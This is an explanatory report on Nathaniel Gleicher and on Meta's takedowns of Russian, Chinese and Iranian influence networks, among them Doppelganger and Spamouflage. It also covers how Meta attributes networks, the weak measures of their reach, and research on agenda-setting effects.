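# Nathaniel Gleicher on the Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence networks Meta took down

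## Gleicher's role and how Meta finds, removes and measures a network

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate for a strategic goal while hiding who is behind it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was itself called Facebook until 2021. It has reported publicly since 2017 on the operations it finds and removes. The best known came from Russia (Doppelganger), China (Spamouflage) and Iran, and others came from firms working for paying clients, such as the Israeli company STOIC. Nathaniel Gleicher has led Meta's security policy since 2018 and has been one of its main public voices on the subject.

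Gleicher trained as a computer scientist and a lawyer, prosecuted cybercrime at the US Department of Justice, and worked on cybersecurity policy at the White House's National Security Council from 2013 to 2015. Facebook hired him from the security company Illumio in early 2018, as Bing reported in *Facebook hires first ever head of cybersecurity policy*. In Frontline's *Nathaniel Gleicher*, a September 2018 interview for American public television, he said that several teams already worked on manipulation and that his task was to connect the investigators, lawyers and product staff. He also acknowledged that Russian activity on social media had not been a focus of his work in government. His role has since grown, and GASA, an alliance against online scams, lists him as Meta's global head of security policy and counter-fraud.

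Much of what people credit to Gleicher came from someone else. His own words are in signed posts, congressional testimony, social media threads and remarks to reporters, but even a signed post can include other people's writing. *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018), published on July 31, has an unsigned introduction, followed by Gleicher's account of what investigators found and an essay by Alex Stamos, who was chief security officer at the time. Regular reports later replaced most such posts. *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues, 2023) has five authors, so its judgments are joint. Its first author is Ben Nimmo, then Meta's global threat intelligence lead. The August 2026 report names no authors. Nimmo and another colleague, David Agranovich, made many of the best-known statements about particular networks.

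### The rule

Meta removes these networks under its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior, or CIB. In the *Testimony of Nathaniel Gleicher* (2019), given to a House subcommittee, he defined CIB as networks of accounts, Pages (public profiles for organizations or causes) or Groups working together to mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. In 2023 Nimmo, Gleicher and their co-authors required a strategic goal, an effort to manipulate public debate, and fake accounts at the center of the operation. The August edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) omits the strategic goal and defines CIB simply as networks that mislead people using false identities. The change is modest, but it means any running total since 2017 mixes cases that investigators judged under different wordings.

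Meta does not judge these networks by the content of their posts. Gleicher (2019) explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what these campaigns share is not provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if real supporters had posted it. Meta acts against them for hiding the organization behind a campaign, faking its popularity or dodging enforcement. In 2023, for example, Meta removed a Chinese network of 4,789 Facebook accounts whose operators posed as Americans and copied posts that politicians of both parties had written on X. They sometimes forgot to delete the "RT" that marks a repost there. A rule based on content would have had to treat the words of sitting senators as suspect. Nimmo and colleagues added that mislabeling real commentary as the work of bots can itself damage trust in democracy.

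Judgments about behavior are harder for outsiders to check than judgments about content, though. Anyone can read a post and form a view of it, but the company holds most of the evidence that one hidden group controls fifty accounts. ISD's *Hoodwinked 2* (2020), a review by a think tank that studies online manipulation, described the policy as "somewhat cloaked in mystery".

Penalties depend on who is responsible. Under the 2019 version of the policy, Facebook removed the accounts directly involved in a domestic campaign. For foreign campaigns, and for campaigns by governments targeting their own citizens, it removed everything on its services belonging to the people and organizations behind them. Ordinary spam and fake "likes" could lead to a warning, a temporary restriction, a lower ranking or removal.

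### From a lead to a takedown

The July 2018 case is the clearest example of a takedown, the removal of a whole network at once, because Facebook described its steps in unusual detail. The lead came from accounts the company had disabled in 2017. They belonged to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organization behind much of the fake American activity around the 2016 election. One of them had shared an event hosted by a Page called "Resisters", and an IRA account had been an administrator of that Page for seven minutes. From these links, investigators found 8 Pages, 17 profiles and 7 Instagram accounts.

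Meta also gets leads from outside the company. Gleicher told Frontline that outside researchers and law enforcement had both contributed to the July case, and that a tip from the security company FireEye had opened one of three inquiries into Iranian accounts that summer. In his testimony he described an FBI tip that arrived 48 hours before the 2018 midterm elections. Many such investigations take weeks or months. Automated systems delete cruder fake accounts, about 2.1 billion of them between January and September 2018. Gleicher compared this to shrinking the haystack in which his investigators look for needles.

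The next problem is attribution, a public finding about which country, organization or people ran the network. Stamos set out four kinds of evidence:

- **Political motive.** Stamos thought a company should not comment on this at all, since it has no spies or intercepted communications with which to test a guess about a government's aims.
- **Coordination between groups.** Sharing secrets, such as stolen documents that nobody has yet published, counts for much more than interacting in public.
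- **Tools and methods.** These can suggest a link but cannot carry an attribution alone, because others can copy them.
- **Technical traces.** Where these are strong, Facebook would name a culprit.

In July 2018 Facebook removed a network without naming its operators because the evidence was not strong enough. An IRA account had been an administrator of one of the network's pages for seven minutes, and some of the methods also pointed toward the IRA. But genuine activists had interacted with IRA material too, and a copycat could have learned the methods from published reports. Facebook could still remove the network because the rule it broke applies no matter who the operators are. Meta sometimes identifies the operators years later. It removed a network aimed at Afghanistan in October 2020 but tied it to Iran's state broadcaster only in 2023, after the operators tried to come back.

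Facebook removed the network in one morning, after sharing its findings with law enforcement, Congress, other technology companies and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Removing a network piecemeal would give its operators time to save what was left. "Resisters" had created an event for a protest in Washington, and five legitimate Pages had agreed to co-host it without knowing who they were working with. Facebook disabled the event, contacted the five Pages' administrators and began notifying the roughly 2,600 users who had shown interest. Meta's current rule, *Inauthentic behaviour*, allows it to leave such uninvolved people and communities in place.

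Meta reports the networks it removes, but more slowly than it used to. Under Gleicher's 2019 policy, Facebook was to announce foreign and government operations when it removed them. Meta's (2026) list of disruptions shows monthly reports from March 2020, quarterly ones from 2022 and roughly two a year by 2026. As of May 2026, the last separate announcement of a CIB takedown on the list was from October 2024. Outsiders may now wait months to learn of a network, which matters when the network targeted an election.

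Meta then uses automated and manual checks to watch for networks that return, and removes new accounts it can connect to old networks. In its August 2026 report, Meta acknowledged that disruption displaces threats and rarely eliminates them, and gave Doppelganger as one example.

### What the published figures measure

Meta's reports usually give the number of accounts, Pages and groups removed, the number of accounts that followed them, and any spending on advertisements. Readers often take the first two as measures of a network's size, or even its influence. But these two counts differ widely in some cases, including one where *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* (Gleicher, 2018) reported about 1.25 million followers.

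| Network | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattributed, July 2018 | 32 | more than 290,000 | Gleicher |
| Around the US midterms, November 2018 | 141 | about 1.25 million | Gleicher |
| China, posing as Americans, 2023 | 4,789 | none given | Nimmo and colleagues |
| France and Spain, 2026 | 38 | about 184,200 on Facebook and 5,400 on Instagram | Meta |

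The largest network here by number of accounts gained no engagement from real communities before Meta removed it, according to Nimmo and colleagues. A large removal can mean that the operators were careless and prolific, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they reached an audience.

Follower counts are better, but they are still a poor measure of audience because they do not show how many people saw a post or how many of the followers were fake or bought. A more useful measure would be authentic engagement, meaning follows, comments, shares and clicks by real people outside the network. The July 2018 post comes closer to this than most because it covers events as well as followers. The network's Pages had created about 30 events, and 1,400 users said they would attend the largest. Together with the five co-hosting Pages, that is decent evidence that real people took part, which the total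 of 290,000 followers could not show.

Advertising figures are also incomplete. The July 2018 network spent about $11,000 on roughly 150 ads. The analysis *Facebook's Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* found it unclear how the company calculated such budgets, which it did not publish for every campaign, and noted that operations do not work through paid ads alone. The figures also exclude activity on other platforms. Spamouflage ran on more than 50 platforms, so its Facebook following reflected only part of the operation.

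James Jacoby, who interviewed Gleicher for Frontline, put it to him that the public has no way to audit this and must take Facebook's word. Gleicher replied that outside experts such as the Atlantic Council and FireEye had published their own analyses of the accounts. This is a fair reply for the accounts Facebook found, but it does not address the ones it missed, which Jacoby had also asked about.

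Takedown data cannot show whether influence operations change minds. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarized a review by Laura Courchesne, Jacob Shapiro and Isra Thange of 82 studies that compared people exposed to an operation with people who were not. The review found that years of exposure to partisan television or radio could shift votes, and that a few days' exposure on social media could shift beliefs or behavior. But only 21 of the studies concerned social media, and none measured effects over weeks or months, the period that matters most in an election campaign. Only one study, of the IRA, looked at a foreign government using social media to sway voters, and it found no effect on the beliefs of American Twitter users. One null result on one platform gives little support either for the claim that such operations do not work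 or for alarm about them.

The question was still open in October 2026, when DiResta (2026) took it up again in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. Belief may also be the wrong thing to measure. In December 2026, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) presented a Clemson University study in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. The researchers followed a Russian campaign's invented stories about Ukraine's President Zelenskyy through social media and into Google searches to learn whether the campaign changed what people talk about. An operation could do that with hardly any followers of its own if others picked up its stories.

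### Perception hacking

One reason Gleicher wants operations described at their true size is "perception hacking," which exploits people's fear of manipulation by making an operation look larger or more effective than it is. He warned of it in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2020), a week before the 2020 US presidential election. "You just play on everyone's fear that it exists," he said, in remarks quoted in The Algemeiner's *Facebook Says Suspected Iranian Hackers Behind US Election Threats Operated in 2019* (2020).

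His main example, then a few days old, involved thousands of threatening emails sent to American voters and a video that purported to show hackers breaking into a voter registration system. US officials blamed Iran, which denied it. Following an FBI tip, investigators found one fake Facebook account, created that month, that had tried to spread the hacking claim. It led them to a mostly dormant network of 29 accounts and Pages that had focused largely on Israel. About 120 accounts followed its Pages, and about 700 people followed its Instagram accounts. Gleicher also cited a 2018 case in which Russian actors falsely claimed to have a large social media presence and to control the outcome of the midterms.

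He called these campaigns "small and ineffective" and argued that the people behind them wanted their importance overstated. The argument about incentives seems right to methodical skeptics and alarmists alike, since an exaggerated warning helps a campaign that is meant to spread fear. The claim about effectiveness needs more support than the post provides. Around 820 followers is a tiny audience, but the emails went straight to voters and did not depend on Facebook, so the follower count doesn't show how many people they frightened. Meta also has an interest in describing the operations on its services as small. Gleicher may still be right about the Iranian case, but his advice not to exaggerate doesn't establish how large the effect was.

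Meta's current rule fits his concern. It forbids claiming to engage in CIB as well as engaging in it, so a false claim is now a violation.

### Who runs the networks

Foreign governments account for a smaller share of these operations than the publicity suggests. In May 2021, when Facebook published a threat report on its takedowns from 2017 to 2020, Gleicher said operators had moved from large campaigns to smaller, more targeted ones. He thought most of the actors, by volume, were after money: scammers, fraudsters, and marketing firms "looking to make a business around deception" (Carrier Management, 2021).

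In December 2022, Gleicher told journalists that two thirds of the more than 200 networks removed since 2017 had aimed wholly or partly at audiences in their own country, according to The Record's *After more than 200 takedowns, Meta confirms covert online campaigns have gone global* (2022). Peterson (2022) reported in *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics on websites* that Russia was the most common origin, with 34 networks, followed by Iran with 29 and Mexico with 13. The Mexican networks targeted audiences in Mexico, sometimes in a single town. Russian networks most often targeted Ukraine, followed by Africa and then the United States.

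By August 2026 Meta had removed 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, out of hundreds from 81 countries. These figures come from the unsigned report, and Gleicher is not known to have commented on them. The main change is the increase in Chinese networks. Facebook removed only two between 2017 and November 2020, while Meta removed five in 2023 alone.

This ranking gives a network of ten accounts the same weight as one of several thousand. It also classifies networks by where they originated, which may not be where the client was. Meta listed the 2026 network in the table above under France and Spain, though its investigators found links to freelancers who were probably working for Russian individuals trying to hide the network's origin.

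## Doppelganger: cloned news sites, blocked advertisements and the dispute over reach

Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation that copies the websites of real news organizations, fills the copies with articles hostile to Ukraine, and uses fake accounts and advertisements to draw readers to them. Meta dates its start to May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022) named it after the cloned sites. Meta has maintained since 2022 that the operation fails to build a real audience, but researchers who counted its advertisements found that they reached millions of accounts.

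### The operation as Meta first described it

Meta gave its first detailed account of Doppelganger in *Taking down coordinated inauthentic behavior from Russia and China* (Nimmo and Torrey, 2022), a September report that Gleicher did not sign. The operators began with small media brands of their own, whose accounts on several services promoted one another. In late May they posted a petition against Germany's "unacceptable generosity" toward Ukrainian refugees, and the vast majority of its Facebook shares came from their own accounts. In June they launched Reliable Recent News, a multilingual news site. Russian diplomatic missions in five countries shared links to it on their Facebook Pages.

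The operators then built more than 60 websites between June 9 and mid-September that copied the layouts, and almost the web addresses, of outlets such as Der Spiegel, The Guardian and Italy's ANSA. One false Guardian article accused Ukraine of staging the killing of civilians in Bucha, a town that Russian troops had occupied. It carried a real Guardian journalist's photo, the timestamp of a genuine article by that journalist, and working links to the paper's live news. The operators published the same story that day in Italian on a false ANSA site and in German on a false Spiegel site. Other articles were less direct. One was about the troubles of German breweries, and the call to lift sanctions on Russia appeared only in a caption at the end of its video.

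The promotion was much cruder. The operators created fake accounts in batches, with profile photos that were probably AI-generated, and an unusual number of the accounts listed Netflix as their employer. Pages had names like "Physically zjc3". A typical account pasted the same link up to a dozen times under posts by popular Pages, including Playboy Germany. The operators also spent about $105,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads. Nimmo explained in a report carried by the US broadcaster GPB that the operators pushed out fakes so fast that they "reached real people before they got caught".

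Meta removed 1,633 Facebook accounts, 703 Pages, one group and 29 Instagram accounts. About 4,000 accounts followed the Pages and 1,500 followed the Instagram accounts. Automated systems had already caught most of the accounts, Pages and ads individually, but people had to recognize that they belonged together. Meta began its investigation only after German journalists had reported on part of the campaign. In November, Meta (2022) reported that the operators had responded to the exposure by setting up hundreds of new websites.

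On December 15, 2022, Meta updated its announcement, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022), to link the network to two Russian companies: Structura National Technologies, an information technology firm, and the Social Design Agency (SDA), a marketing and political consulting firm. The European Union sanctioned both in July 2023, and the US Treasury did so in March 2024. Meta later said that several groups of operators appeared to be involved, and that some of the activity had links to people at a Moscow university for diplomats.

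In 2024 someone leaked thousands of the SDA's files to journalists, which gave outsiders a way to check the company's role. Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025), in *Influence by Design*, matched 76 cartoons from the leak to 360 Doppelganger ads on Meta's services. About two thirds of the cartoons had appeared in an ad within a week of the SDA's artists creating them, which would be hard to explain if someone else ran the ads.

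### Gleicher's two judgments

At a press briefing in February 2023, Gleicher gave his first judgment of Russia's covert online activity during the war, which included Doppelganger and a second network. According to AFP's *Russia turns to spam tactics in online war on Ukraine* (2023), he said it looked more like something from "a spammer's playbook" than the stealthier Russian operations Meta had disrupted before. He saw "almost a bit of desperation" in the operators' attempts to come back, and said they were not having much success.

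That August, he called Doppelganger the largest and most aggressively persistent influence operation from Russia that Meta had seen since 2017 (Chapman, 2023, *Meta fights sprawling Chinese 'Spamouflage' operation*). Meta's threat report used nearly the same words, so this was also the company's assessment.

An operation can be both the "largest" and a "spammer". Size and persistence describe what the operators put in: accounts, web addresses, money and repeated attempts to return. The comparison with spam describes how they spread their material. Spammers need volume because filters stop most of what they send, and they can afford to lose accounts that cost them little. A very large operation may therefore be large because its methods are crude.

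The comparison fits the cloned websites less well, since they took skill to build. In Michigan Public's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest* (2023), Nimmo noted a "very strange disconnect" between the intricate sites and the careless posting. He wondered whether the operators were trying to reach an audience or only to show their paymasters that they were posting a lot. The leaked files give his suspicion some support. SDA staff collected foreign press coverage of Doppelganger for reports on their work, and counted fact-checkers' articles about their stories as a sign of success. A contractor paid for activity can continue for years without influencing anyone, so Doppelganger's persistence is poor evidence that it works.

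### How the operation changed

By August 2023 the operators had added clones of The Washington Post, Fox News and two Israeli news sites, and false sites for NATO, the German police and the French foreign ministry. Meta had blocked more than 2,000 of the operators' web addresses. To get around the blocks, they posted links to unrelated addresses that forwarded the reader. DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* described the redirects in March 2024. An ad led to a page of nonsensical text, where a hidden script sent the browser to a second site. That site appeared to check the visitor's location before forwarding them to the clone, so a reviewer in the wrong country might never have seen the clone.

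In May 2024 Meta described the pattern as "smash-and-grab", a phrase its staff had used since 2022. It meant spending heavily despite a very high detection rate and daily account losses. The main comments in CyberScoop's *Russian influence op keeps trying but struggles to win hearts and minds* came from two of Gleicher's colleagues. Mike Dvilyanski, Meta's head of threat investigations, said the operators had stopped posting links to their cloned sites on Meta's services in April. Agranovich called their content "crude and largely ineffective at building authentic audiences".

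By late 2024 the campaign's ads on Meta's services were images with a few words and no link. Meta called these "memes to nowhere" in its February 2025 report and attributed the change to its blocking of the operation's web addresses. That is probably right, though the cloned sites stayed online for use on other platforms. Losing the links also hurt the operators less than the nickname suggests, because someone who sees a cartoon about Germany bankrupting itself for Ukraine gets the message without clicking on anything.

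In late January 2026 the activity suddenly stopped for more than a month. Meta gave no reason in its August 2026 report. The operation returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, where it attacked the opposition Tisza party ahead of the election. In late May it resumed targeting France and Germany, but not Israel.

Meanwhile, the organizations behind Doppelganger had started smaller campaigns. One of these organizations is ANO Dialog, a state-linked body that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. The US Justice Department has tied it to Doppelganger's early infrastructure.

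| Operator and main targets | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|
| SDA: the EU and Ukraine | 21 | about 1,300 on Facebook |
| ANO Dialog: Armenia and Armenians abroad | 51 | about 9,600 on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram |
| ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm: Moldova, the US, Ukraine and several African countries | 144 | about 8,000 on Facebook and 900 on Instagram |

The SDA network ran fake local news brands and brought back the old forwarding links. The Armenian network promoted a party and a Russian-Armenian billionaire in the June 2026 parliamentary election, partly through AI-made personas. The third network combined propaganda with opinion polls, asking leading questions and then advertising the answers as neutral statistics. In the United States, it promoted Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, while surveying Americans on whether they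 viewed him positively.

These campaigns fit Gleicher's 2023 description less well. The network that Meta removed in 2022 had more than 2,300 accounts and Pages but only about 5,500 followers, while the Armenian network had 51 accounts and Pages and up to 20,000 followers. Meta did not say how many of those followers were real. Still, building a local brand and gathering followers is closer to the older Russian style than to spam. Gleicher is not known to have commented on the offshoots.

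### Did anyone see it?

The evidence on fake accounts favors Meta. The security company Recorded Future's *Obfuscation and AI Content in the Russian Influence Network "Doppelgänger"* (2023) examined more than 800 social media accounts posting links to false Ukrainian news sites. It found negligible views, likes and shares, and no significant engagement from authentic users.

Advertising is different because advertisers buy an audience instead of building one. In February 2025, Meta said its systems quickly blocked the vast majority of Doppelganger's attempts to run ads or acquire accounts, "typically before anyone sees them". It used the same phrase about ads again in August 2026.

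Researchers can test such statements against Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements. Since August 2023 the library has covered all ads aimed at people in the EU, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires, and has shown how many accounts each one reached. In *No Embargo In Sight*, an April 2024 study by the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin used software to find political ads with matching or near-matching text. They identified 3,826 pro-Russian ads that had run in France and Germany since August 2023, with a combined reach of 38 million. That total counts people once for each ad they saw, so the number of different people was smaller. Check First's *Unchecked Political Ads* added 275 ads from May 2024, just before the European Parliament elections, with a combined reach of about 3.1 million in Italy, France, Germany and Poland. In both studies the average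 ad reached roughly 10,000 accounts, so Meta did not stop these ads before people saw them.

It is less clear how quickly Meta dealt with them afterward. AI Forensics found that Meta had moderated fewer than 20% of the ads. In CNRS News' *Russian propaganda floods Europe's social networks*, Bouchaud said that users had seen the moderated ads at least 2.6 million times before Meta acted. But the AI Forensics study was about Meta's rule on political advertising, and may have missed ads that disappeared because Meta removed the Page behind them. DFRLab identified 568 ads and found that they and their Pages usually vanished within a day.

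In November 2023, however, an ad with an SDA cartoon reached more than 4,130 people in Germany in just one day, for $100 at most, and Meta approved 34 more copies over the weekend. The library can also understate the total. After Meta deleted ads aimed at Ukraine, DFRLab could no longer find them there.

Meta's claim and the researchers' counts are compatible. Meta counts every attempt, including ads that never ran, while the researchers count only the ads that ran. *Influence by Design* drew on more than 8,000 ads from August 2023 to October 2024. If Meta had blocked 95% of all attempts, those 8,000 would be the 5% that got through out of 160,000. Meta could settle the dispute by publishing the number of attempts and the number of ads that ran. As of July 2025, EU DisinfoLab knew of no public update from Meta to the $105,000 it had reported for 2022.

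Reach is also a poor measure of attention, and clicks are a better one. The leak included 480 screenshots from the SDA's advertising accounts. From May to July 2022, the ads in them appeared on screens at least 15.2 million times and drew at least 74,000 clicks. They cost about $48,000, or around 65 cents a click, and reached a far larger audience than the 5,500 followers in Meta's takedown report would suggest.

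The figures for 2023 and 2024 are less reliable. Bouchaud and colleagues estimated about 192,000 clicks by applying the average click rate from 2022, 0.57%, to the later ads that contained links. This assumes that people clicked as readily as before, although Meta said the odd-looking forwarding links had reduced click rates. Bouchaud and colleagues also estimated that Meta earned about $330,000 from the SDA's ads after the EU had sanctioned the SDA. Their summary gives 123,000 clicks and $338,000 without explaining the difference.

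Bavaria's intelligence service counted 828,842 clicks on two of the operation's servers between May 2023 and July 2024, across 7,983 campaigns, an average of about 104 per campaign. EU DisinfoLab, which published the breakdown, did not separate the clicks by platform, and some may have come from bots or researchers. Even so, the operation was more successful at getting people to its sites than Gleicher's remark in early 2023 implied.

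Meta's reply to *Influence by Design*, as AFP reported it in Kyiv Post in January 2025, did not address the numbers. The company referred to its earlier threat reports, in one of which it had acknowledged the ads. It said it had been "the first tech company to uncover the campaign" and had blocked tens of thousands of posts.

The SDA's own files offer stronger support for Meta's claim. In minutes from June 24, 2024, staff recorded that political advertising on Facebook was "100% disabled" in Germany, though loopholes remained in France, Italy and Poland. The quarterly figures behind the $330,000 estimate also stop in July 2024. Meta's claim is therefore more plausible for the later ads, which had no links, than for the year before them. But these independent studies end in October 2024, and the only evidence for the period since is Meta's own account.

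### Storm-1516 and the limits of engagement

Even a full count of views and clicks could miss the kind of effect that the Clemson University researchers Warren, Linvill and Saucier looked for in *State-sponsored agenda setting* (2026). They studied a different Russian campaign, which Microsoft named Storm-1516. Its operators invent a story, place it online and pay influencers with real followings to spread it, until ordinary users repeat it without knowing where it came from.

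Between July 2023 and December 2024 the campaign released 11 false stories claiming that Zelenskyy or his wife had bought luxuries, including yachts, a Bugatti and Cartier jewelry. Almost nobody had mentioned the couple alongside these items before, so the stories were easy to track. For each story, the researchers calculated what share of posts on X about the Zelenskyys contained its keywords, and compared the week of its release and the four weeks after with the four weeks before. They did the same with Google searches. They also had a language model classify 40,000 posts to see whether talk of corruption had grown overall or the new stories had only displaced other accusations.

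| Share of posts or searches about the Zelenskyys | Before release | Change in the week of release | Change one week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with the story's keywords | under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points |
| X posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | no clear change |
| Google searches with the story's keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points |

The effects were large but brief, and none was statistically detectable by the third week after release. The campaign made up for this by repeating itself. Over the whole 18 months, the share of posts implying corruption was about one percentage point, or about a tenth, higher than it would otherwise have been.

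The study counted posts and searches rather than people, and someone may search for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" because they doubt the story. Other news could have caused a rise in any single week, but it is unlikely to explain all 11. Fake accounts may have written some of the posts, but the results held when the researchers excluded the accounts with the fewest followers.

Warren and colleagues conclude that earlier studies that found no effect on beliefs or votes could understate the effect, because they counted anyone who heard a story second-hand as unexposed. They also conclude that propaganda may not need to change beliefs if politicians respond to what their supporters appear to be talking about. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that changing the conversation "can sometimes be just as powerful as changing somebody's mind". The researchers' example is Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican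 member of Congress, who shared the yacht story while arguing against funding Ukraine. The study shows that the conversation changed, but not that any policy did, and Greene may well have opposed the funding anyway.

If they are right, authentic engagement is a good test of whether a network's own accounts found an audience, but it doesn't reliably measure the reach of a campaign that relies on other people to repeat its stories.

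This does not mean Doppelganger succeeded unnoticed. Its fake accounts drew little response, and its ads did not come from influencers people already followed. The Clemson method would also be hard to apply, because Doppelganger's main themes, such as energy prices and the cost of helping Ukraine, were already common in German and French politics and contain no word like "Cartier" that could be used to trace a post back to the operation.

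## Spamouflage and the Iranian networks: mass posting and invented people

Spamouflage is a Chinese influence operation that posts the same material in as many places as it can. Iranian operators have more often invented a few people and news brands and tried to make them believable. Meta has usually said that neither method won over many real people. The evidence is strong for Spamouflage and weaker for some of the Iranian networks.

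### How Spamouflage worked

Researchers at Graphika, a company that maps online networks, named the operation in September 2019. *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests* (Nimmo, Eib and Tamora, 2019) described hijacked and fake accounts that attacked the protesters on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. The accounts mixed political posts with random videos and pictures, using spam as camouflage. The researchers judged the network prolific but "ultimately low-impact".

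Nimmo had moved to Meta by August 2023, when the company removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts in what it called its largest single takedown. The investigation began with public reports of a campaign against a human rights group on other platforms in late 2022. In *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report*, Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) traced the activity to clusters of fake accounts in many parts of China. Posting in each cluster followed a workday schedule, rising in mid-morning and early afternoon, Beijing time, pausing for lunch and supper, and rising again in the evening. Clusters hundreds of miles apart went online through the same proxy servers, often in the United States. The investigators concluded that the operators got both their internet access and their instructions from a central source.

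Hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" comments, written in the first person, on sites including X, Reddit, Tumblr and a Canadian forum. Some operators pasted in a serial number with the comment, apparently from a numbered list.

In 2019 Spamouflage's operators concentrated on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. As those companies got better at catching them, they began planting articles on smaller sites, including forums in Nigeria and Australia, and posting the links on Facebook. By 2023 they were using more than 50 platforms, and a single account would typically post the same article five to ten times over a few days. To blame the United States for COVID-19, they uploaded a 66-page "research paper" that consistently misspelled the names of its main figures. They made two videos promoting the paper, wrote an article citing the paper and both videos, and spread links to the article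 across Facebook, X, Reddit and other services.

There were so many copies in so many places that no single company could remove an article for good. Nimmo and his co-authors were not sure this was intentional, and thought the operators might just have been trying to meet a production quota.

Carelessness helped Meta link the clusters. A misspelled headline like "Rummors and truth of COVID-19" is easy to search for. Similar mistakes, machine translations and posting patterns connected the accounts found in 2022 to others that Meta had been removing since August 2019. Nimmo told Michigan Public that researchers had long suspected these were all one operation but had not been able to prove it.

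Meta also found links to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement". It did not publish the evidence, and the wording leaves open whether those people were acting on orders. The Michigan Public story opened with the stronger claim that Chinese law enforcement was "behind" the operation.

### Half a million followers in the wrong countries

About 560,000 accounts followed Spamouflage's Pages, roughly a hundred times the following that Meta reported for Doppelganger in 2022. The operators targeted Taiwan, the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan and Chinese speakers around the world, but their followers came mostly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil. Meta explained that the operators had bought Pages from spam businesses, which had already filled them with fake followers. One Page that had advertised lingerie in Chinese abruptly switched to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan.

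Only about 870 accounts followed the 15 Instagram accounts, and fewer than ten joined the 15 groups. These smaller counts are probably a better guide to what the operators could attract by themselves.

Nimmo called Spamouflage the "largest, though unsuccessful" covert influence operation that Meta knew of. The phrase is sometimes attributed to Gleicher, but in Chapman's article he speaks only about Doppelganger. He is also not among the threat report's seven authors. Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, announced the removal in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*.

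On Meta's own services, "unsuccessful" seems right. Nimmo was more careful about the rest of the internet, saying only that nothing suggested the operation was "systematically landing any kind of audience yet". Real influencers on Twitter and YouTube had shared its material a few times. The operators could also have had aims besides reaching an audience. They repeatedly attacked individual critics, such as the New Yorker journalist Jiayang Fan, and a stream of hostile posts can intimidate its target even if nobody else reads them, which engagement figures don't measure.

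### Gleicher's posts on China

Gleicher's own statements about China concern smaller networks. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China*, announced that Facebook had removed five accounts, seven Pages and three groups after a tip from Twitter. The Pages posed as news organizations and likened Hong Kong's protesters to cockroaches and Islamic State fighters. About 15,500 accounts followed the Pages. He reported links to "individuals associated with the Chinese government" but did not say whether the network had any effect.

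Gleicher's September 2020 post (Facebook, 2020) described 181 accounts, Pages and groups run from Fujian province. According to Axios' *Facebook takes down Chinese campaign aimed at U.S. election* (2020), this was the first Chinese network the company had caught posting about American politics. Gleicher told reporters there was no evidence at that point of a link to the government. The operators posted both for and against Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Pete Buttigieg, and Gleicher wrote that the American part of the network "gained almost no following".

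But the operators put the least effort into the United States. They focused mostly on Southeast Asia, where they posed as locals, wrote in Filipino and covered issues that mattered to Filipinos working abroad. About 133,000 accounts followed the network's Pages and 59,000 joined its groups, though the operators spent only $60 on ads. Facebook did not say how many of these accounts were real. Still, the network looks quite different from Spamouflage, which suggests that the operators' method matters more than the country they work from.

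In *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in November 2023, Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues (2023) wrote that most of that year's five Chinese networks had failed to build authentic audiences. This is the closest thing to a general verdict on China that Gleicher put his name to. One of the five networks relied on personas, with 13 accounts posing as journalists, lawyers and activists. Some claimed to support Tibetan independence while accusing the Dalai Lama of corruption. About 1,400 accounts joined the network's groups. In mid-2023, a few accounts from the much larger network of fake Americans changed their names and photos to pose as Indians and started liking its posts.

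### Chinese networks in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Meta removed a Chinese network aimed at Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan before the network had built a meaningful audience, according to The Record's *Meta says it disrupted influence operations linked to China, Iran, Romania*. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, contains no Chinese case study.

Chinese operators were still active, though, and researchers were finding them on X. In February, ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026) discussed 130 accounts that posed as ordinary Australians, Americans and Filipinos. Clemson University researchers had identified them, and X suspended the network. The same month, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described a network on X that defended Beijing's treatment of the Uyghurs, closely followed Spamouflage's methods and was busiest during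 Chinese business hours.

On August 27, X announced a much bigger find of about 200,000 "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts". Only 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, mainly to complain about data centers and electricity prices. DiResta noted in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that politicians were already describing this as 200,000 accounts manufacturing opposition to data centers. X did not name the accounts or their operators, or explain what the rest of the accounts had been doing.

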